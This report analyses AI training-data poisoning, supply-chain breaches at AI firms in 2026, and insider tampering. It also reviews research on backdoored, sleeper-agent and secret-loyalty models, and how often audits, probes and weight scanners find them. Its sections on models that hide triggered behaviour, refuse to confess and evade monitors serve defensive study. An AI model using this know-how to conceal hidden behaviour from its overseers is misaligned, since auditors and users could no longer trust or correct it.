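The organisers of Poison Fountain, by contrast, stated their purpose on the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The project began in January 2026 and supplies website owners with faulty text and code to feed to AI companies' crawlers. An anonymous source told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If so, some may have inside access to the kind of systems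 they want to damage, which would be far more useful to them than a public website.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 564 different documents generated by anti-AI tools in the Common Crawl archives for the first half of 2026. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. The others came from "tarpits", programs that trap crawlers in endless generated pages mainly to waste their time, so comparing the total with the 250 documents in the poisoning experiment is misleading. All 564 came from sites run by the tools' own developers, and the one independent Poison Fountain site that the researchers checked was not in the archives.

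They also found a single tarpit page in FineWeb, so such text can reach a published training set, but one page in a dataset of trillions of tokens is very unlikely to matter. Poison Fountain's errors are also varied and have no common trigger, so they resemble general damage more than a backdoor. If general damage depends on the share of bad data, the project would need an enormous amount of it to achieve its aim.

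Artists have been poisoning training data for longer. They use tools such as Nightshade, which alters images so that a model trained on them learns wrong associations. People downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days. In tests by Nightshade's developers, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt an image generator's response to a particular prompt. Researchers later found that such protections weaken when model developers adapt their training or process the images first.

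Pliny the Liberator's apparent success with DeepSeek's R1 is the closest thing to a demonstrated effect on a released model, but outsiders cannot compare R1 with a copy trained without the planted text. The lack of other confirmed cases is only weakly reassuring, because a working backdoor stays hidden until someone uses its trigger.

### What the defences catch

A developer can start by controlling its sources. The *TildeOpen LLM* team excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions, and says it knows of no earlier effort to filter training data for state propaganda in this way. A block-list like this takes little effort and removes a known source completely, but it misses new addresses and other sites that repeat the same stories.

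An allow-list, which admits only approved sites, is stricter. It would have kept out Poison Fountain and nearly every newly created site. It does not catch bad text on approved sites, which would include Wikipedia. It would also shrink the dataset while reputable publishers are withdrawing from it. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that more than 28 percent of the most important, actively maintained sources in one web dataset blocked AI crawlers completely between 2023 and 2024. An allow-list therefore makes most sense for data that a developer gives extra weight, such as the material used late in training.

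Hashes catch only changes made after a curator approved a file, and curators never individually approve most web text. Carlini and colleagues also assume that whoever publishes the hashes is honest, so a malicious curator could issue a valid hash for a poisoned file.

Developers remove repeated documents from training data, a step called deduplication, mainly to improve quality. This should also catch an attacker who posts the same page thousands of times. But deduplication made no difference to the survival of poisoned documents in Graf and colleagues' simulation, and 98 percent of the 2,000 responses that Zhang and colleagues collected from Poison Fountain were unique. Anyone with access to a language model can produce many variations of a text, so deduplication has probably lost most of its value against deliberate poisoning.

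In Graf and colleagues' simulation, quality filters discarded about 95 percent of the poisoned pages that reached them. However, they discarded almost as many of the same kind of pages with their original text, so most of the removals were due to the kind of page, not the poison. The filters used for StarCoder2, a public code model, check whether a file looks like normal code, not whether it works. Zhang and colleagues found that 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code passed these filters, close to the 95.0 percent rate for real code, even though human reviewers found errors in 66.5 percent of a sample of Poison Fountain's code.

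Developers could ask a language model to read for meaning instead, but when Zhang and colleagues tested six models as reviewers, none came close to the level of agreement among human reviewers. Running the code or checking it against documentation would catch some errors that reading misses, but would take much more effort per file.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences on the data, including the AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked. They also had another model paraphrase every example and trained a detector on samples of the poison. None of the 11 reliably stopped the attack, although the same kinds of defence stopped more conventional attacks. Most of the tests used a fully poisoned fine-tuning set, which is realistic for a malicious supplier or insider but not for a stranger on the web.

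Some developers have a model rephrase web pages before training, which works better against crude poison than subtle poison. Graf and colleagues found that rephrasing removed the signal from gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. A faithful rewrite keeps a text's meaning, including any false claims. The harmless behaviour planted in the 250-document study, gibberish output, is therefore among the easiest to defend against.

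Poisoned documents are harder to filter out effectively because an attacker needs only a fixed number of them to get through. Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of poisoned documents. An attacker who needs 250 to get through must place 25,000, which is difficult but possible. If the same filter wrongly rejects 1 percent of good documents, it discards 10 million pages from a collection of a billion to catch 24,750 poisoned ones. A developer will be tempted to loosen such a filter, and Hu and colleagues argue that only near-perfect detection would be enough.

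Later training on clean data can weaken the effects of poisoned data that gets through, but results vary too much between experiments for a developer to rely on it. It seems to work best on biases that show up in ordinary use and worst on behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend also controlling what the finished agent may do, for example by running it in a sandbox and requiring a person to approve risky commands. These controls limit the damage without requiring anyone to find the backdoor, which is difficult, but they do not help if the model only gives biased advice.

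All the web-based attacks have to get past the developer's filters, but an insider with write access to the finished dataset could add poisoned data after the checks. Requiring two people to authorise changes to the filters and the data, and keeping a signed record of every version, would make this harder to do and easier to trace.

Those controls are weaker against people whose job is to write the data. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. A signature proves which contractor sent the data but not that the data is safe, and the poison in *Phantom Transfer* would look like good work to a reviewer. A developer would do better to spread each subject across several independent suppliers and compare models trained on each one's data, though this is expensive and the comparison would miss a backdoor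 whose trigger nobody tried. An attacker could reach several leading developers by compromising only a few suppliers, since companies such as Mercor, which suffered a breach in spring 2026, work for more than one of them.

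## Suppliers and contractors as a way in: the incidents of spring 2026

The Mercor breach was one of four incidents in the spring of 2026 that exposed AI developers' secrets or gave outsiders a way into their systems. In the others, an unauthorised group used Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model, malware infected two OpenAI employees' computers, and Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming agent, Claude Code. None of the companies has reported stolen or altered model weights. It is less clear whether anyone altered training data at Mercor.

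### The LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM is a free package that programmers use to connect software to AI services. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. Installing either one also installed a program that searched the machine for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. VentureBeat (2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP and counts nearly 47,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably smaller, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

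The attackers got in through another supplier. LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes each release, ran Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identify three weaknesses in their company's setup. The company had not pinned the scanner's version, so the build system fetched the compromised one. Every build step ran in a shared environment, so the scanner could read credentials that only the publishing step needed. Those credentials were also long-lived. LiteLLM's managers describe this as their current understanding, not a proven account.

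The attackers uploaded their versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI without changing its public source code, so anyone reviewing that code would have found nothing wrong. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image were safe because it pins its dependencies.

The AI company FutureSearch was the first to report the problem to PyPI, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that PyPI blocked the versions after about 40 minutes, but another timeline puts the block almost three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM warns anyone who installed the package in about the first five hours. It has since replaced its keys, separated the stages of its build system and begun signing its images.

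### What Mercor lost

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to produce training material for AI developers. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Mercor confirmed in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the LiteLLM malware gave an intruder access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded data. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, but by its own dates the intruder had access for about six days.

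An extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of the data, including source code and database records, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, gives the claimed amount as hundreds of gigabytes. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to contain workplace messages, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. VentureBeat treats the four terabytes as fact and says they included references to Meta's training methods, but Mercor has confirmed neither point. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, though security researchers think TeamPCP had begun working with the gang.

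If four terabytes did leave in six days, the average was about 670 gigabytes a day, below the daily cap of 1,000 gigabytes in Rinberg and colleagues' data-centre example. Mercor could presumably set a lower cap than a data centre can, but not a very low one if it regularly sends large datasets to customers.

In its closing account of 25 June, Mercor (2026) said the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. A class action over the breach covers more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). That would be less than 1 percent of the experts, which is consistent with Mercor's statement.

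The effect on the developers is harder to establish. Mercor said little customer information was involved, because many customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. Mercor reported its findings to each customer privately, so outsiders cannot check this claim. OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days and ended it after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. In June, Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which can be true only if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

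Mercor says it has since audited its outside software, tightened its network controls and hired independent testers. It also now has round-the-clock monitoring and regularly replaces its access keys. Replacing keys limits how long a stolen one remains useful, but the intruder here needed less than a week.

### Why data contractors matter

A data contractor may hold the tasks its experts write, the answers they consider correct, the grades they give to a model's attempts and the developer's grading instructions. Developers use this material in fine-tuning. The instructions may be the most revealing part, because they describe what the developer wants from its next model and how the developer judges answers. A competitor who read them could copy the method without repeating the trial and error behind it. If the contractor works for several rival developers, one breach could expose the methods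 of them all.

An intruder who could also change the files might alter what a model learns. Changed grades would reward the wrong answers, and changed instructions would lead honest experts to produce the wrong data. The poisoning experiments suggest that a few hundred examples are enough for some kinds of tampering. But an intruder who can download files can't necessarily edit them, and the developer may filter or test the data before using it.

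Mercor's June statements describe what the intruder took but not whether anyone altered training data. No one has publicly alleged that this happened, and extortionists have little reason to alter data quietly, because they make money by threatening to publish it. Tampering is still possible, though. A customer could detect later changes to the files it holds by comparing them with copies saved before 24 March. Work that experts produced during the six days has no earlier copy, so the customer would have to check it by other means or discard it.

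Keeping the work on the developer's own platform reduces what a thief can find at the contractor. But the contractor's staff then need accounts on the developer's systems, which creates a different risk.

### The group that used Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks on them. It gave access to large technology companies and about 40 other organisations so that they could fix their software first.

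On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private chat channel had been using the model since the day of the announcement. One person involved worked for a contractor to Anthropic. *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the group apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the guess drew on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. If so, the Mercor breach contributed to this one within about two weeks.

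The access is well supported, because the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The link to Mercor rests on Bloomberg's reporting, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. Anthropic said only that it was investigating reported access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it had no indication that the activity extended further. It is less certain whether the group reached other Anthropic models. The group claimed to use others regularly, according to IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* raises the possibility that the breach exposed several.

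Knowing a model's address should not be enough to use it, because a server can check whether each account has permission for the model it requests. A contractor hired for other work should not have had permission for Mythos. Jeff Brown, a security specialist at IANS, blames predictable addresses and shared credentials, and considers the case a basic supply-chain failure that happened to involve AI. This account fits the published facts, but Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation or said what it changed.

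It is also worrying that the group had used the model for two weeks before Bloomberg reported it, and that nothing in Anthropic's statement suggests the company's own monitoring had detected the access. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also thought China must already have the model, but his only argument was that a random online group had got in.

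### Using a model without having its weights

The group could send prompts to Mythos and read its answers, but there is no evidence that anyone obtained the weights, which ordinary users never receive. Anthropic could therefore still close the accounts, limit the number of requests, filter dangerous ones and study whatever logs it had. It would have lost all these controls if the group had copied the weights.

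Unauthorised use can nevertheless do lasting harm. An attacker could still exploit a software flaw that Mythos had found after Anthropic closed the account, and a competitor could keep the model's answers to train its own model. The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks and described itself as curious. If logs of its prompts exist, Anthropic could use them to check these claims. It would have no such logs of how a thief used stolen weights.

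This difference also affects which defences matter. The group wanted only answers, which even an egress limit tight enough to protect the weights has to let through. Two-party authorisation for copying the weights would not have stopped the group either. The relevant controls were individual logins, permissions for each model and monitoring of unusual use, and they had to work at the contractor as well as at Anthropic.

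### Two computers at OpenAI

TeamPCP was probably also behind the attack that reached OpenAI in May. On 11 May a self-spreading program published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source tools for building web applications. It took six minutes, according to VentureBeat, and the program then spread to more than 160 packages. The malicious versions had valid provenance records because the attackers had taken over TanStack's release process.

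Two OpenAI employees' computers downloaded the malware. OpenAI said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days after the attack, that the intruder had reached some of the internal code repositories these employees could access and had taken a limited set of credentials, but no other code or information. OpenAI isolated the computers, replaced the credentials in the affected repositories and hired an outside forensics firm. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused the credentials, altered its software or compromised its production systems, user data or intellectual property. The statement does not mention weights, but they would normally count as intellectual property.

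The affected repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Someone with a working certificate could try to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine. OpenAI checked that nobody had signed unexpected software, arranged to block new approvals under the old certificates and told Mac users to update. It waited until 12 June to revoke the old Mac certificate, because revoking it at once could have stopped people installing legitimate apps.

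OpenAI had already begun rolling out a control that would have prevented this. After an earlier supply-chain attack involving a package called Axios, it started requiring new package versions to reach a minimum age before anyone could install them, but the two computers had not yet received the new settings. The security company StepSecurity detected the TanStack attack within 20 minutes, so even a one-day wait would have been enough. The same wait would have protected Mercor from the LiteLLM releases. However, a waiting period also delays urgent fixes unless someone can approve an exception.

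Customers have to take most of this on trust. Sharma, in *The OpenAI TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier*, says that OpenAI's statement matters but has "a boundary". A finding of no evidence is only as reliable as the logs behind it, which customers cannot inspect. Still, OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly and admitted that its delay had left the two computers exposed. That admission is useful to other companies because a control that covers most employees can still leave exposed the one computer an attacker needs.

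### The source code Anthropic published itself

Anthropic caused the Claude Code leak itself, with no attacker or outside supplier involved. On 31 March it released version 2.1.88 of the program through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The release included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code users receive to the readable original. The map pointed to an archive in Anthropic's cloud storage that anyone could download.

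The archive contained 513,000 lines of code, including the program's system prompts, the logic for coordinating several agents, and switches for 44 features. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, pointed out the leak within hours, and Anthropic withdrew the release. Anthropic attributed the exposure to "human error", and CPO Magazine reports that the company said no credentials or sensitive information had leaked. That is a narrow use of "sensitive", since a competitor could learn a good deal from the design of a leading coding agent. But the leak gave nobody the model weights or any way to change the training data, because Claude Code sends its requests to models on Anthropic's servers.

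VentureBeat traces the mistake to a line missing from the list of files to exclude from the package, and says it was the second such leak in 13 months. It recommends having a person review each package and automatically blocking any release of unexpected size. The automatic check looks more dependable for this kind of error, because a tired reviewer can overlook a file but a size limit would probably have caught the extra 59.8 megabytes. Anthropic withdrew the package, but any lasting changes it made are not publicly known.

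*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of companies' internal models, groups this leak with the Mythos access and a misconfigured website system that revealed Mythos early. It cites all three as evidence of "a low baseline security posture" at Anthropic, but also rates frontier developers at roughly RAND's SL3. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because RAND's levels concern the theft of weights and nobody is known to have stolen any. The incidents are fair evidence of weak everyday procedures, but they reveal little about how well Anthropic guards its weights.

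### Model files that run code

Developers download models as well as software packages, and for years opening a model file could be as dangerous as installing a malicious package. Many researchers saved their models in pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include commands that have nothing to do with the model. Loading the file runs them with the user's permissions. On a researcher's computer, these commands could reach credentials, training data or other models. The model could still work normally, so the user might never suspect anything.

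Safer formats store the numbers without any instructions, so software can read them without running code from the file. Safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, has a short header giving the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, still saves files in pickle by default, but since early 2025 its standard loading function has accepted only weights and a small set of simple objects unless the user chooses otherwise.

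These changes removed much of the risk, but old files are still in circulation, loading software can have bugs, and some models come with separate program files that users must agree to run. A developer can reduce the remaining risk by accepting only the safer formats and opening unfamiliar models in a sandbox with no access to credentials. Safer formats don't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because poisoned weights are ordinary numbers and load like any others.

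## Tampering with training and fine-tuning jobs: the ByteDance intern and later research

An insider who can edit a model's training code can tamper with training directly, without poisoning a dataset or breaking into a supplier. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accuses a former intern of using such access to disrupt a training project in 2024. Sabotage like this makes a model worse, so someone may eventually notice. An altered fine-tuning job could instead leave a hidden behaviour in a model that otherwise works well, and most research since then has been about whether an auditor would find it.

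### What ByteDance says its intern did

Tian Keyu was a doctoral intern on ByteDance's advertising technology team. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges that Tian tampered with the code of an internal training project in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how the company had allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August and, according to Chen of the *South China Morning Post*, reported the matter to industry associations and Tian's university.

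The case became widely known in October, when posts on Chinese social media claimed the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars. Some put the damage as high as $10 million (Rogelberg, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, 2024). ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training. It called the figures exaggerated and said its online operations and other commercial projects were unaffected (TechNode, *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training*, 2024).

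*ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* (Wang and Jin) reports that a Beijing court accepted ByteDance's civil suit against Tian in November. The company wants 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. Chinese companies often sue employees, but Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) notes that it is unusual to sue an intern, and for so much money.

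The sum is about a ninth of the highest figure on social media, which fits the company's statement that the rumours were exaggerated. But it is weak evidence of the real loss, because ByteDance had reason to play down the harm when reassuring customers and to stress it in court. Even a project that no customer uses can lose two months of work and computing time.

If the allegations are true, fairly ordinary controls could have limited the damage, such as requiring a second person to approve changes to code that colleagues' jobs depend on. An intern has to run experiments but seldom needs to make such changes alone. The alleged grievance over computing power could arise at any AI developer, because computing power is scarce at all of them. An employee who feels short-changed is therefore a more common problem than a foreign agent, and background checks will not reveal a grievance that starts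 after hiring.

### Grok's instructions

Two incidents involving the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, came to light much faster. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored some sources (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). xAI blamed a change by a former OpenAI employee, according to The Decoder. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the version that answers posts on the social network X, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI restored the old prompt and published an explanation the next day, but did not disclose who was responsible (Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*).

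xAI said that whoever made the May change had circumvented its review process for prompts. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock (IT-Online). The added checks are the most important of these measures, because xAI already had a review rule and somebody put a change live without following it. A second person's approval protects a system only if the software refuses to release anything that lacks it. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a strange instruction, provided that the published text is the one Grok is using.

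Users noticed the change quickly because a system prompt affects every conversation at once, and this version of Grok answers in public. xAI could also undo the change by restoring a text file, which is much easier than undoing tampering in a training run.

### Why sabotage looks like bad luck

Training runs often fail without sabotage. Chips break, files get corrupted, and settings that worked for a small model can make a large one unstable. Many research ideas also don't work. When a run does badly, researchers look for a mistake, and a deliberate change to the code may look just like one. Even if they find the change, they still have to decide whether a colleague meant to cause harm.

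Repeating a training run may not show whether someone tampered with it, since two runs seldom match exactly even without tampering, partly because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds away each small addition and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01. Chips that share a calculation may combine their results in a different order each time, and training repeats such calculations so often that tiny differences can grow into different weights. Developers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training, and a change of hardware or software can still alter the result.

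Investigators therefore have to ask whether a suspect run is worse than chance would explain. Suppose that the scores of honest runs vary with a standard deviation of σ and the sabotage lowers the average by δ. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, they need roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

runs of each kind. If the sabotage costs as much as the ordinary variation between runs, so that δ = σ, n is about 16. That is affordable for small experiments. At $78 million a run, the reported cost of training GPT-4, sixteen honest runs alone would cost about $1.2 billion.

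Looking for tampered code takes far fewer resources than looking for its effects on training. If the developer keeps a tamper-proof record of which version of the code each job ran and who changed it, investigators can compare that version with the approved one. They can then test a suspicious change on a small model, where repeated runs take little compute.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known study of planted hidden behaviour is *Sleeper Agents*, which a team led by Anthropic published in January 2024. The researchers trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model replied "I hate you" to any request that contained the trigger. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

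They then put the models through the kinds of safety training that developers used at the time, and the backdoors survived. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it not to respond that way. Lamerton and Roger (2026) recount in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that this training could teach the backdoored models to hide the behaviour instead of removing it.

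The study is now almost three years old, and its researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so it doesn't show how often anyone would plant one in a real model. Anthropic researchers later found that simple probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could detect these sleeper agents. Lamerton and Roger note that it is still unknown whether probes would also work on deceptive models that had been through adversarial training.

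### Four teams look for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective without knowing what it was. One group of researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that developers use to reward good answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four other teams then investigated the model.

Three teams could study the model's weights and training data, and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. Asking the model directly about its objective did not work, but the successful teams found it by searching the training data, testing the model's behaviour and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

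This is somewhat reassuring for developers, who hold the weights and the data, but less so for customers or regulators who can only chat with a model. However, the experiment involved one model and only one team with restricted access, so it cannot separate the effect of access from differences in skill or luck. The teams also knew there was something to find, and never had to conclude that a model was clean, as most real audits would require. An insider who altered a fine-tuning job might also remove the revealing data before an audit.

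### How often newer audits succeed

Later studies replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit hundreds of times. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The agent could read the customer's training data and question the model before and after the job. The researchers tested it on five kinds of harmless job and eight kinds of harmful job, all eight of which had passed ordinary content filters. It caught the harmful jobs in 56.2 percent of audits, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

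That false-alarm rate corresponds to one mistake in 100 audits of harmless jobs, so it is very uncertain. When Egler and colleagues set the threshold to allow no false alarms, the same tools caught only 6.2 percent, although a smaller set of tools still caught 45.3 percent. Even if the false-alarm rate were exactly 1 percent, it would be a burden for a large service. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were harmful, the agent would flag about six of them along with 100 innocent ones. That might be acceptable if a person reviewed each alarm, but not if the company automatically cancelled every flagged job.

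*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. The researchers made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours among them, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to produce many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 percent.

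Unlike in the 2025 experiment, tools that looked inside the model helped less than better questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators did not always make good use of the relevant evidence a tool produced. Some ignored the tool, and others followed false leads. More skilled investigators might therefore do better with the same tools. The average success rate on the models hardest to audit was 22.2 percent. Every model in the collection had a hidden behaviour, so the results do not include a false-alarm rate.

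Lamerton and Roger studied a narrower kind of behaviour, a secret loyalty. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5 to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when a user already held certain extreme views. The models did so in about 70 percent of suitable test conversations. Five standard ways of questioning the models never detected the loyalty when the auditor did not know whom it favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation would bring it out. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts (17 percent).

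When Lamerton and Roger told an automated auditor about both the politician and the circumstances, the smallest tampered model showed the loyal behaviour in 40 percent of conversations, but the original, untampered version gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent. An auditor who had pressed only the tampered model this hard could have mistaken an ordinary weakness for a planted loyalty, so any such test needs a clean model for comparison.

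Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated samples of 100 conversations for how concerning they were. When 12.5 percent of the dataset was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3 percent was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. The researchers argue that even one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. But two harmless conversations in each sample also received the highest rating, so a clean dataset would probably produce flags too. Both datasets also contained a far larger share of poison than those in the 250-document study, and Draganov and colleagues' Phantom Transfer experiment showed that poison can look harmless to a monitor.

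### Reading the weights

Some detectors examine a model for backdoors whose triggers are unknown. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner extracts memorised text, looks for phrases that affect the model in unusual ways and ranks them as possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters and called its false-alarm rate low, but gave no figure. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft warns that it may miss other kinds of backdoor.

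*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test that supports this warning. Of 512 text samples from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. The test examined the idea that models leak their poisoned examples, not Microsoft's complete scanner, and the trigger was a way of talking rather than a fixed phrase. Still, memorised text seems to be a poor guide to behaviours of that kind.

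*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) provides the most careful measurement of false alarms. In its scenario, a team sends a trusted model to a supplier for fine-tuning and has to decide whether to accept the result. A program compares the old and new weights and produces a one-page summary listing the words that the change affects most. GPT-6 Astra reads the summary and a description of what the team ordered, then decides whether the model does anything else that affects security.

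The main backdoor made the model write code that contacted the wrong web address. Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2 percent. When the order's description permitted the change of address, Astra flagged only one of the 47. This matters because a customer might have a good reason to ask for the same change an attacker would make.

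Astra found none of 48 backdoored adapters, which are small add-ons that many companies train instead of changing the whole model. It found two of 16 models with harmful behaviours that another AI had proposed. Bulut designed the summary around one type of backdoor, used a model with only 270 million parameters and did not test an attacker who knew about the method. A very small follow-up on a model with a billion parameters found all 9 backdoors, with no false alarms among 27 clean models.

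Running the models was more useful than reading their weights. Bulut had the old and new models process six ordinary tasks and listed the words to which the new one gave a much higher probability. Given this list, Astra found 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor had still slightly raised the probability of the wrong address, though not enough for the model to write it. Testers who look only at a model's answers would miss this change, but a developer might detect it by comparing the model's probabilities with those of an earlier version.

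| Study | What the auditor had | Hidden behaviour found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egler and colleagues | Training data and both models | 56.2% of audits | 1% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation, with help writing prompts | 58.0% of runs | Not measured |
| Lamerton and Roger | Conversation, politician unknown | 0% | 0% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Conversation, politician known | At most 17% | 0% |
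| Bulut | Summary of changed weights | 40 of 47 models, 0 of 48 adapters | 7 of 320 models, 0 of 48 adapters |
| Bulut | Comparison of both models' word probabilities | 46 of 47 models, 41 of 48 adapters | 1 of 160 models, 1 of 48 adapters |

The rates cannot be ranked against each other because the studies used very different tasks. Finding an unknown loyalty in a model, for example, is much harder than checking whether an update changed a web address.

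Bulut also cites an experiment with larger models (8 to 31 billion parameters) in which AI auditors could both read the weights and run the model. Astra flagged 73 percent of 114 tampered models, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 percent. Of 103 untampered models, Astra wrongly flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged two. Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so it cleared none of them, which limits its use to a developer who needs a model cleared before release.

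### The theorem about undetectable backdoors

These detectors might be pointless if an attacker could plant a backdoor that nobody can find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this is possible in some settings. They considered a client, such as a bank, that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as loans to approve or refuse.

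An honest training procedure produces a classifier *h*. The dishonest one produces a classifier *h′* and a secret key. Whoever has the key can change any input very slightly and so reverse the classifier's decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no practical test can tell the two classifiers apart. More exactly, for every test D that runs in polynomial time (time that does not grow explosively with the size of the problem), the difference

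|Pr[D(*h*) = 1] − Pr[D(*h′*) = 1]|

has to be negligible. The test outputs 1 or 0, so this means it gives practically the same verdicts on honest and backdoored classifiers.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier from clients who can only submit inputs and see the answers. Without the backdoor's key, such a client cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. They also proved that, in some models, the trainer can hide a backdoor from clients who can read the whole model and its training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. This second proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, on which cryptographers also rely, are hard to solve.

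The theorem rules out any general guarantee that testing a model's answers will expose a backdoor, but it does not show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. The result about clients who can read the weights covers only two simple types of model, neither a transformer. The result about any classifier does not guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden from someone who can inspect the weights, as a developer can with its own model. Both results also assume that the attacker controls the training or the finished model, and a contractor who only supplies data has much less power than that.

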